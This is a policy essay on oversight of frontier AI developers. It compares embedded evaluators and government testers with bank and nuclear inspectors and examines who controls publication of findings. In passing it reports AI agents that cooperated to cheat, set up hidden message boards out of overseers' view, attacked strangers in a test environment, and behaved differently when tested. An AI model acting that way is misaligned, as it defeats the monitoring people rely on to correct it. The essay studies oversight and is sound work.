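CAISI's agreements with developers are the closest arrangement in regular use to placing government staff inside companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed, which brought the total to five companies, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes.

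The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

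The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, meaning rooms and computers that the government has approved for secret material. NIST did not explain where the model runs during these tests. A company could install a copy on government computers, which would give the government something close to weight access. It could also run the model itself in a cleared facility, which might give the government no more than a private interface.

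Secrecy is necessary because some test questions are dangerous in themselves. Suppose a model explains how to make a weapon component and includes a step that no published source contains. It takes a tester with the right clearance, not just knowledge of the public literature, to tell whether the model has invented nonsense or worked out the part that governments keep secret. But writing the question down or marking the answer may reveal which step matters, so the test has to stay in a secure room.

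Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, suggests a way to use secret knowledge without sending inspectors to the company. The agency's specialists tested whether Claude would help users with nuclear weapons. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that they could safely share, but not all the reasons behind it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. The agency's findings about Claude itself are not public.

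In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a second American route, a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government asks participating developers for access to any model above a secret threshold, for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies. That limit is longer than the week or less that AISI and Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

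The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, helps set the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that outsiders cannot catch the NSA's errors. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reports that many details of the process between the White House and the companies remain confidential.

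As far as is known, both routes are still arm's-length evaluation. They give the government access to models, sometimes without safeguards and sometimes in secret, but they don't let officials watch how a company trains its models or how it responds to alarms.

### What government inspectors would add

Secret threat information would help government staff inside a company mainly with assessing security. An intelligence officer who knows how a foreign spy service steals data can judge whether a developer's defences would stop it, which METR probably can't do. The same officer would have no obvious advantage in working out why OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat, because the secret information useful for that belongs to the company.

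Legal power would matter in more cases. An inspector with statutory powers at OpenAI in July could have ordered the company to keep its agents' messages and a usable copy of the research model, whereas an assessor could only have asked. A company that gives such an inspector false answers also risks legal penalties.

CAISI has no such power under its agreements, which NIST describes as "driving voluntary product improvements". AISI likewise calls its safeguard work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for an evaluation and fine a developer that refuses, but it doesn't station anyone in a developer's office.

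A government team also needs no fee from the company, so it has one less reason to go easy on it. But officials have their own interests in AI models, whereas bank inspectors seldom benefit from a bank's bad loans. An agency that hacks foreign networks may want a model that is good at hacking, and other departments buy AI products.

### What inspectors found in Italian banks

*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019), a study of surprise inspections of small Italian banks from 2010 to 2017, offers evidence on whether inspectors learn things that written reports leave out.

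Italian banks report their finances to the Bank of Italy every month. They have a motive to understate their bad loans, because admitting that a borrower won't repay reduces the bank's capital, which regulators require to stay above a minimum. A bank near the minimum may lend a failing firm more money so that the firm can keep up its payments and the loan still looks healthy.

Supervisors tend to inspect the banks they worry about, so comparing inspected banks with all the others would not show what inspections do. The Bank of Italy's procedure makes a fairer comparison possible. Each year the central bank screened around 290 mutual banks, which lend mostly to local businesses, and excluded about half as sound enough. A computer program ranked the remaining 143 or so, partly by factors such as geography and the date of the last inspection. The central bank inspected about 77 of these and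 left out the other 66 largely because it had too few inspectors.

Passalacqua and colleagues treat this as nearly random and compare how the two groups changed:

effect = (change at inspected banks) − (change at eligible banks that were not inspected)

The subtraction removes the effect of a local recession that creates bad loans at both kinds of bank. The two groups had also followed parallel trends before the inspections, as one would expect if the choice between them was close to random.

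About five inspectors arrived unannounced for each inspection, which took 66 days on average and as many as 142. They read the original loan applications, the papers behind each approval, collateral records, and the bank's emails with its borrowers, none of which are in the monthly reports. They could then check whether the bank had described a loan honestly, and could force the bank to reclassify it.

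In the quarter after an inspection began, the inspected banks' bad loans rose by about 3.6% compared with the uninspected group, and then levelled off. The money they set aside against bad loans rose by 3.8%. A typical uninspected bank had €38 million of bad loans, so 3.6% is roughly €1.4 million. Passalacqua and colleagues also report 12%, the sum of the effects over four quarters. Since each quarter's effect is measured on the total stock of bad loans, that sum seems to count the same loans more than once, so 3.6% is the safer figure.

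The 3.6% correction is an average across honest and dishonest banks, so it may look small for sixty-six days of work by five people. The inspections also led banks to cut total lending by about 2.5%, with the entire cut falling on the firms in the worst condition. Lending recovered within two years. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more people to monitor their own lending.

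The study has two weaknesses. The Bank of Italy added about seven banks to each year's inspection plan because of outside information, such as a whistleblower's tip, and those banks were presumably more likely to be hiding something. Passalacqua and colleagues checked their results by comparing inspected banks only with one another, using the different months in which inspectors arrived, and found similar results. The second weakness is harder to fix. Inspectors could overrule the bank, so the rise in bad loans reflects their judgement as well as the bank's concealment, and some of them may have been too strict.

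Even so, this is better evidence than anything available on AI companies. The uninspected banks filed reports every month, but inspectors still found losses that were missing from those reports.

### Is it the visit or the order that follows?

The Italian inspectors had the emails, the element of surprise and the power to compel. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages, so the result shouldn't be credited entirely to the inspectors' presence in the building.

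Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, come closer to separating them. They studied how European supervisors dealt with large banks' loans on offices, shops and other commercial property. In 2021 and 2022 inspectors visited 22 banks for up to three months each. Supervisors examined another 15 remotely, and 44 similar banks received neither treatment. The researchers measured the coverage ratio, which is the money a bank has set aside divided by its bad property loans.

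After the visits, the ratio rose by 12 to 14.5 percentage points compared with the untreated banks, and the effect lasted at least two years. The desk reviews also had an effect, but it disappeared after two quarters and was too small to distinguish from zero when averaged over the whole period.

These results favor on-site inspection, but the visits themselves may not explain the difference. The inspectors issued 297 demands and recommendations to their 22 banks, an average of 13.5 each, while the desk reviewers issued 76 to their 15, or about five each. Inspections also typically ended in binding orders, and a desk reviewer who issued as many might have had a similar effect. The two groups of banks differed as well, because supervisors chose them by risk. Those that got desk reviews had on average two and a half times as much property lending. Jo and colleagues sensibly describe their results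 as associations rather than causal effects.

Supervisors can also catch false reports by computer. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) studies Brazil, where the central bank uses software to analyse banks' data and decide where to intervene. Those interventions, too, made banks reveal inconsistencies in the risks they had reported and lend less to weak firms. The central bank could do this because it had detailed data to compare. No government gets similar data from AI developers. Requiring developers to submit monitoring logs every month might achieve some of the intended benefits of embedding staff, with far fewer people.

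### When the inspector gets too comfortable

In 2009 the New York Fed, a branch of the US central bank, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School what it should learn from the financial crisis. Beim worked through the summer with eight of its senior officials. His report was confidential, so he could be blunt. It became public only because a commission investigating the crisis obtained it and posted it online.

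Beim found that supervisors at the New York Fed deferred to their bosses and that the organisation deferred to the banks. In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), he calls this the "weak form" of regulatory capture, in which a regulator has rules that companies dislike but doesn't enforce them firmly. In the strong form, a regulator gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors. Beim saw a great deal of the weak form but no sign that the New York Fed put the banks' interests before the public's.

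Regulatory capture can apparently happen fast. CU Times' *N.Y. Fed report stirs corporate CU failures* (2014) quotes one supervisor from the report: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in." METR's first embedded assessor also spent three weeks at Anthropic. The quote is one person's remark in a footnote, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

One of Beim's two explanations is that able regulators in mid-career hope for a better-paid job at a bank and don't want to be remembered as a nuisance. His example is the official who led supervision of Goldman Sachs and left for GE Capital in 2013. Beim is speculating about this official's motives, but the incentive is real, and it must be at least as strong for people who test AI models.

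His other explanation applies even to people who have no wish to change jobs. Around 1980, Beim was a banker building up a business in swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, and the New York Fed asked him to explain them. He spent several hours doing so, quite openly, but the officials still had only an elementary understanding of them. Regulators can demand data, he says, but they need bankers to explain what it means, and bankers do that for people they get along with. An examiner who picks fights will therefore get only the facts she asked for.

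Bloomberg News' *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump* notes that examiners who worked inside the banks relied on good relationships to do their jobs and often believed a non-confrontational style helped. They may have been right, since a talkative engineer could have cleared up METR's early confusion about the OpenAI message board.

Beim, who wrote the report, had himself advised the New York Fed in 1997 to monitor banks continuously instead of relying on a single year-end examination, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Charnock and colleagues now recommend continuous assessment for AI companies, for equally good reasons.

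Seeing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. According to National Review's account of an inquiry by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, a team of specialists recommended a full examination in 2009 of the JPMorgan Chase unit that later ran up the "London Whale" trading losses. The New York Fed never carried out the examination.

Beim's evidence is also limited because it comes from interviews at one institution, after a crisis that had embarrassed the people involved, with no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. Beim himself thinks all regulators face the same problem. So the report shows that supervisors with access to the banks were often timid, but it can't show that they would have been less timid if they had worked elsewhere.

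The Bank of Italy guarded against this when it chose its inspection teams. Three of the five inspectors came from Rome and two from the local branch, and a local inspector could not lead. The local inspectors knew the area's businesses and could tell when a file looked wrong, while those from Rome would not meet the bank's managers socially.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have government inspectors permanently on site. Charnock and colleagues cite the federal rule that requires a plant's operator to give these inspectors office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff are not allowed to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors' access is very close to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised, except that the operator can't limit them to a list of people they may talk to.

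| Inspectors | Notice | Time on site | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Italy, small banks | None | 66 days on average | Yes, including forced reclassification of loans |
| European supervisors, property loans | Formal notice | Up to three months | Yes, binding orders |
| New York Fed, before 2009 | Continuing presence | Continuing | Yes, but often reluctant to use it |
| Nuclear resident inspectors | Permanent presence; staff may not warn of arrivals | Permanent | Yes |
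| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Agreed in advance | Six days | No |

Nuclear inspection is a weaker model for AI than the similar wording makes it seem. A reactor's design changes slowly, and inspectors check it against detailed written rules. An AI company can change its monitoring software in an afternoon, and there is no agreement yet on what that software should catch.

### Which features carry over to AI

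Unannounced checks should work well at AI companies too, at least for checking how a company behaves. Banks that know the date of a test can tidy up for it, which is why the Bank of Italy kept its list secret. Every inside assessment of an AI company so far has begun with a negotiation, so the company has known who was coming and what they would look at. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessments among the options. An assessor already in the building could easily do one by picking a day and asking to see every alarm from the previous night.

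There are too few leading AI developers to inspect a random half of them and leave the rest as a comparison group, so nobody will be able to repeat the Italian study on them. But an assessor could still choose at random which training run to examine or which week of logs to read. The company would then have a reason to keep all its runs and logs in order, and the results would provide some evidence about the ones nobody examined.

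It would also make sense to mix permanent assessors, who know where the records are and what the jargon means, with outsiders who come in to lead each formal review. Limits on inspectors taking a job with the company afterwards are harder to copy. Beim wanted to bar regulators from the industry for three years after they leave. AISI depends on people who have worked at the leading AI developers, so a rule that strict might leave a government with independent inspectors who don't understand what they are inspecting. A shorter ban with decent pay during it seems more realistic.

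An Italian bank inspector compares a loan with a definition and a figure that the bank has already reported. The biggest difference at an AI company is that an inspector has no such figure to correct, because AI developers don't report how many of their agents misbehaved last month on any common definition. Until governments require such figures, an inspector's first job there would be to produce them.

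Inspecting a loan also doesn't change it, but some AI models behave differently when tested. AI inspectors therefore have even more reason to read the records of ordinary work, where the Italian inspectors did best.

Italian banks that the Bank of Italy inspected more than once went an average of 1,360 days, or nearly four years, between visits. AI companies would release several generations of models in that time. Inspectors would have to visit them much more often or stay permanently, and the New York Fed's experience is a warning about permanent presence.

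### Proposals for a permanent presence

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht wants someone from METR or a similar group, rather than from the government, to be stationed permanently inside each leading developer. That person would read the Slack channels, look through logs, sit in the cafeteria and report to the government.

He argues first that the American government lacks the skills. He also thinks that if one department builds a team and then loses the contest to run AI policy, its expertise will be wasted, whereas an outside group can work for whoever wins. He adds that company staff already know the outside evaluators and will talk to them, but if NSA specialists joined a Slack channel, "the channel would go quiet". Finally, he thinks stationing officials in private companies would be too intrusive, and compares the idea to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

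The argument about rapport is the strongest of these, and it agrees with what Beim saw in banking. Beim also thinks rapport is how the trouble starts. Leicht recognises this, and expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires companies to admit them, because they will no longer need an invitation. That is plausible, but the New York Fed's supervisors had legal authority and deferred anyway.

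He may also overestimate how popular the outside groups are. He writes that "almost everyone likes them", but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. An administration that distrusts the evaluators is unlikely to rely on what they tell it.

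A compromise would be to use the research centres that the US government already funds for defence work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists proposes them as independent assessors under Executive Order 14409. They have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The proposal is for testing models, but the centres could also supply inspectors. Those inspectors would be unfamiliar with the developer at first, and the centres would have to compete with developers for staff.

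Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a private auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. The state gets a regular inspection without employing an inspector, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Charnock and colleagues would involve government even less, as somewhere to report a serious problem that the company and its board have failed to deal with.

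All of these schemes need someone in government who can understand what the assessors report. Leicht admits that evaluators will need oversight too, so the state must build some expertise of its own. In the United States, the obvious place for it is CAISI, whose staff have recently been asked to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

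## Who controls access and publication

An evaluator inside a company may be allowed to publish only a small part of what it learns. METR, for example, read Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not tell its readers what they were. The terms of an assessment therefore have to cover what the evaluator may see, what it may repeat, and to whom. They might let an evaluator tell the company's board but not the public, or a government but not other developers.

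The assessments that go unpublished may be the ones with the worst findings. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 20 of them. If companies block publication of half of those 20, readers see 90 reports, 10 of which describe a serious problem. The rate would appear to be about 11%, when it is actually 20%. Readers who knew that 100 assessments had been done could at least ask about the missing ten. Readers of METR's Frontier Risk Report could not do the same, because any company could withdraw from the project without METR disclosing it.

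### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's reports on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came out under several sets of terms. For the September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR wrote the first draft of a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary then appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR disclosed this process, but a reader can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

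METR published a review on 20 October under terms that looked harsher. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

For its two November reports on the pace of AI research, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures let readers see which conclusions they have to take on trust. But METR found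 some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic redacted heavily in November and not at all in October, when it also had a veto. The subject matter probably explains most of the difference. The October review assessed the argument in a single internal document, while the November study drew on training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, which would be valuable to a competitor. A veto can still do harm that nobody sees, because evaluators may soften a draft to get it approved, and a review that the company blocks is never published.

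Anthropic has promised better terms to the METR team now working in its offices. According to EconoTimes, the company says it cannot veto findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information. However, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. The promise would be more convincing if someone else settled disputes, perhaps a lawyer or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality agreement.

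### The reasons for secrecy

Besides guarding against misuse, Anthropic withholds commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training. It told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

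This argument deserves some weight, because faster AI research was the danger METR was studying. If Anthropic has found a good way to get AI agents to run experiments, a full public account could speed up its rivals within weeks and leave everyone less time to find problems. But Anthropic's commercial interest would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which motive was behind any one of them. The argument is also weaker for a total such as the growth in staff numbers, which would teach rivals much less than a research method they could copy.

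In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own opinion, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence about the risks and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult questions.

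Cotra expects this to help in three ways. Developers find it socially and legally difficult to share detailed information privately with competitors, so they mostly learn about one another's safety practices from public documents. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could also join the debate about standards. And if evaluators have to show their evidence, people can tell which of them are competent and which are too friendly with the company.

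Cotra offers METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as an example. METR explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. METR's main November report, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that standard because of Anthropic's redactions.

Rivals could learn from a public report how to monitor their agents, which is Cotra's first benefit, but they could also learn how to speed up their research, which is Anthropic's worry. Evaluators could therefore publish evidence about misbehaviour and monitoring soon and fairly fully, except for details that would help an attacker. Evidence about how a company trains its models faster may have to wait, though probably not for long, because training methods go out of date within months.

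### What Apollo can repeat from OpenAI

Under an additional rule in its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in May. Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records, if its access covers them, or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers will then know that something is missing, but they probably won't know what it is.

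This rule is partly sensible, because employees misremember things or know only their own part of the company, and a good investigator would look for a second source anyway. But asking for an attestation also reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard. If Apollo may interview only a short list of employees, the company could often guess who said it. An engineer who realises this may decide not to mention the monitor.

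OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is welcome but hard to enforce, because embarrassing facts about a company's monitoring are nearly always confidential too. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and it has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

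OpenAI employees had a recent reason to be careful with outsiders. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the researchers had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

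Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They also wrote that statements about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been an integral part of working at OpenAI. OpenAI answered the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said it had dismissed them after an investigation, and not because they had raised safety concerns.

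Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Either way, the dismissals are likely to affect embedded assessment, because staff who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs will be more hesitant to talk to an assessor. OpenAI's list of approved employees, which critics dislike for good reasons, may help a little here, because people on the list know they are allowed to talk. An employee who has noticed something wrong but is not on the list is in a much worse position.

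### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

Two weeks before the news of the dismissals, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about the terms that evaluators should get. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. Several others work for groups that do this kind of evaluation, including Transluce and METR, so they were partly proposing terms for themselves.

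The letter would allow companies to redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Under its proposals, companies would limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators publish their methods, the nature of their access and the terms they worked under. Evaluators would also be able to reach the company's board promptly, without anyone filtering what they say.

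| Arrangement | Company's power over the text | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | Could review and edit the draft | A summary that both sides had worked on |
| METR on misalignment, October | Could veto the review or redact any part | The full review, as Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR on the pace of research, November | Could redact any non-public information | Its conclusions, and where redactions affected them |
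| METR's team in Anthropic's offices | No veto; can redact within set categories and decides what fits them | Its findings, after redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Can request redaction of confidential material | Two reports; employees' statements only with attestation or independent proof |
| Evaluator Forum's minimum | Temporary redaction to protect a few critical interests | Findings, evidence, methods and terms |

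The time limit is the most useful of these ideas. Anthropic's argument about accelerating rivals gets weaker every month, so a redaction that expires after a year would do the company little harm. The limit would also discourage a company from hiding something merely because it was embarrassing, since the public would eventually be able to read it. Information that could help someone build a weapon would need a permanent exemption from the limit.

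Access to the board matters when an evaluator can't publish, because directors can delay a release or demand an explanation from the chief executive. Apollo Research fears that the findings won't carry enough weight in decisions, and a board that has read the whole report could also give them that weight.

The letter also says that evaluators should be independent: companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's ownership would have disqualified Goodfire under the letter's conditions.

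Evaluators should also have protection from retaliation, including hostile lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. The letter does not specify who would provide the money. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. A larger gap is the lack of protection for staff who speak candidly in the one-to-one conversations the letter calls for. The dispute at OpenAI suggests that staff may need protection more than evaluators do.

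None of this binds the companies. Anthropic and other companies have promised, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but they could keep that promise under almost any of the terms in the table. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that Sam Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access was much stronger.

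### When one government controls another's access

Like METR, AISI cannot force a company to give it access. Developers share models with it voluntarily before release, and in September 2026 it became clear that its access also depended on the American government.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. An administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and justified the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies".

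Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the world's best-funded government testing body, although METR had been able to test it. AISI acknowledged that it had no access. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access quickly.

There is a reasonable case for letting American agencies go first with a model that is very good at hacking, because it gives them time to repair their own systems. But outside testers often get only a week or two before a release, so even a short delay could use up all of AISI's time. The model would then reach the public without a British test, even though AISI has far more money than its American counterpart.

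The White House reportedly reversed the request in October. AISI published results for Mythos 5.1 in its simulated hacking challenges that month, so it got to use the model within weeks. Still, the episode shows that AISI can lose access even when it has done nothing wrong and the developer doesn't want to exclude it. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar restriction could presumably also keep British staff out of an American developer's offices, even if the company had invited them.

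### American testing behind closed doors

CAISI has better access than AISI to American officials and classified information, but it tells the public less. ABC News reported that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The change is fairly recent, since its assessments, mostly of Chinese models, continued until at least August 2026. Even before CAISI stopped publishing, the public learned the details of its work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards largely from the companies.

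According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House has also asked CAISI's staff for informal reports, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Governments normally want to hear from their own experts, and a serious finding ought to reach the White House quickly, but informal reporting leaves little record. Outsiders might never know if the White House asked the centre to play down a finding about an American company or to test a foreign one more harshly. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

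The rules for testing are partly secret as well. The US government finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish the text. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an adversary might learn from a published hacking threshold which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Publishing who makes the decision, how long it may take and whether a company can appeal seems less dangerous. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies or the developers are following them.

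An embedded government team might learn more than any other evaluator and publish less. METR needed one organisation's permission to publish its evidence about Anthropic. A CAISI team in the same offices would have to protect the company's trade secrets, and might also need approval from political superiors and from officials who protect classified information. This is an inference, since no such team has published anything.

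AISI's record is a partial counterexample. It published a frank account of how its own test environment let AI agents attack strangers, and it described Mythos 5's behaviour in terms unflattering to Anthropic. So a government body can publish embarrassing findings, including about itself. But AISI had run that test on its own computers and held all the records. When it used confidential information from OpenAI and Anthropic to work on their safeguards, it left the companies to publish the findings. A government team inside a company would nearly always be in that position.

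### Do findings have to be public?

A government could reply that publication is a poor measure of success because testing is meant to make AI safer. Good evidence supports this. OpenAI quickly fixed the vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and would have had the same reason to fix them if nobody had written about them. The nuclear weapons specialists who tested Claude kept their findings secret but shared warning signs that let Anthropic build a classifier. Anthropic also discovered a serious incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

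Secrecy can also make people more honest, as it did for David Beim at the New York Fed. Engineers may admit more to someone who won't quote them.

Private reporting works best when the problem is a specific flaw that the company wants to fix, as OpenAI did with the risk of attackers taking over ChatGPT Agent. It works less well when a fix is expensive or would delay a release, since the company can acknowledge the report without acting on it. It also can't correct a misleading public statement. Readers of Anthropic's public risk report learned how close the company might be to its own threshold only because METR was free to publish a calculation from the private version.

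Private findings don't reach other developers either. If an assessor at one company discovers that agents have learned to set up hidden message boards, every developer that runs thousands of agents needs to know. A government that assessed several companies could warn the others without naming the company where the problem was found. This would be an advantage over a non-profit with a separate confidentiality agreement with each company. CAISI is better placed than anyone to do this, but it would first need staff inside several companies.

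Governments can also act on secret findings themselves, by delaying a model or protecting hospitals and power stations from attacks the model makes easier. Legislators and voters then have to trust that the agency tested the right things and understood the results. The Federation of American Scientists has raised this objection to the NSA's secret threshold. When an agency publishes its findings, METR, AISI and many bloggers can point out its mistakes.

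A government team could deal with much of this by publishing a short notice for each assessment. The notice would name the company and the dates, describe in general terms what the team could see, and state whether anyone had removed a finding from the public version. It would contain no trade secrets and, for most assessments, nothing classified. Such notices for CAISI's evaluations so far would have told the public which companies' models it had tested and how many of the results it was withholding.
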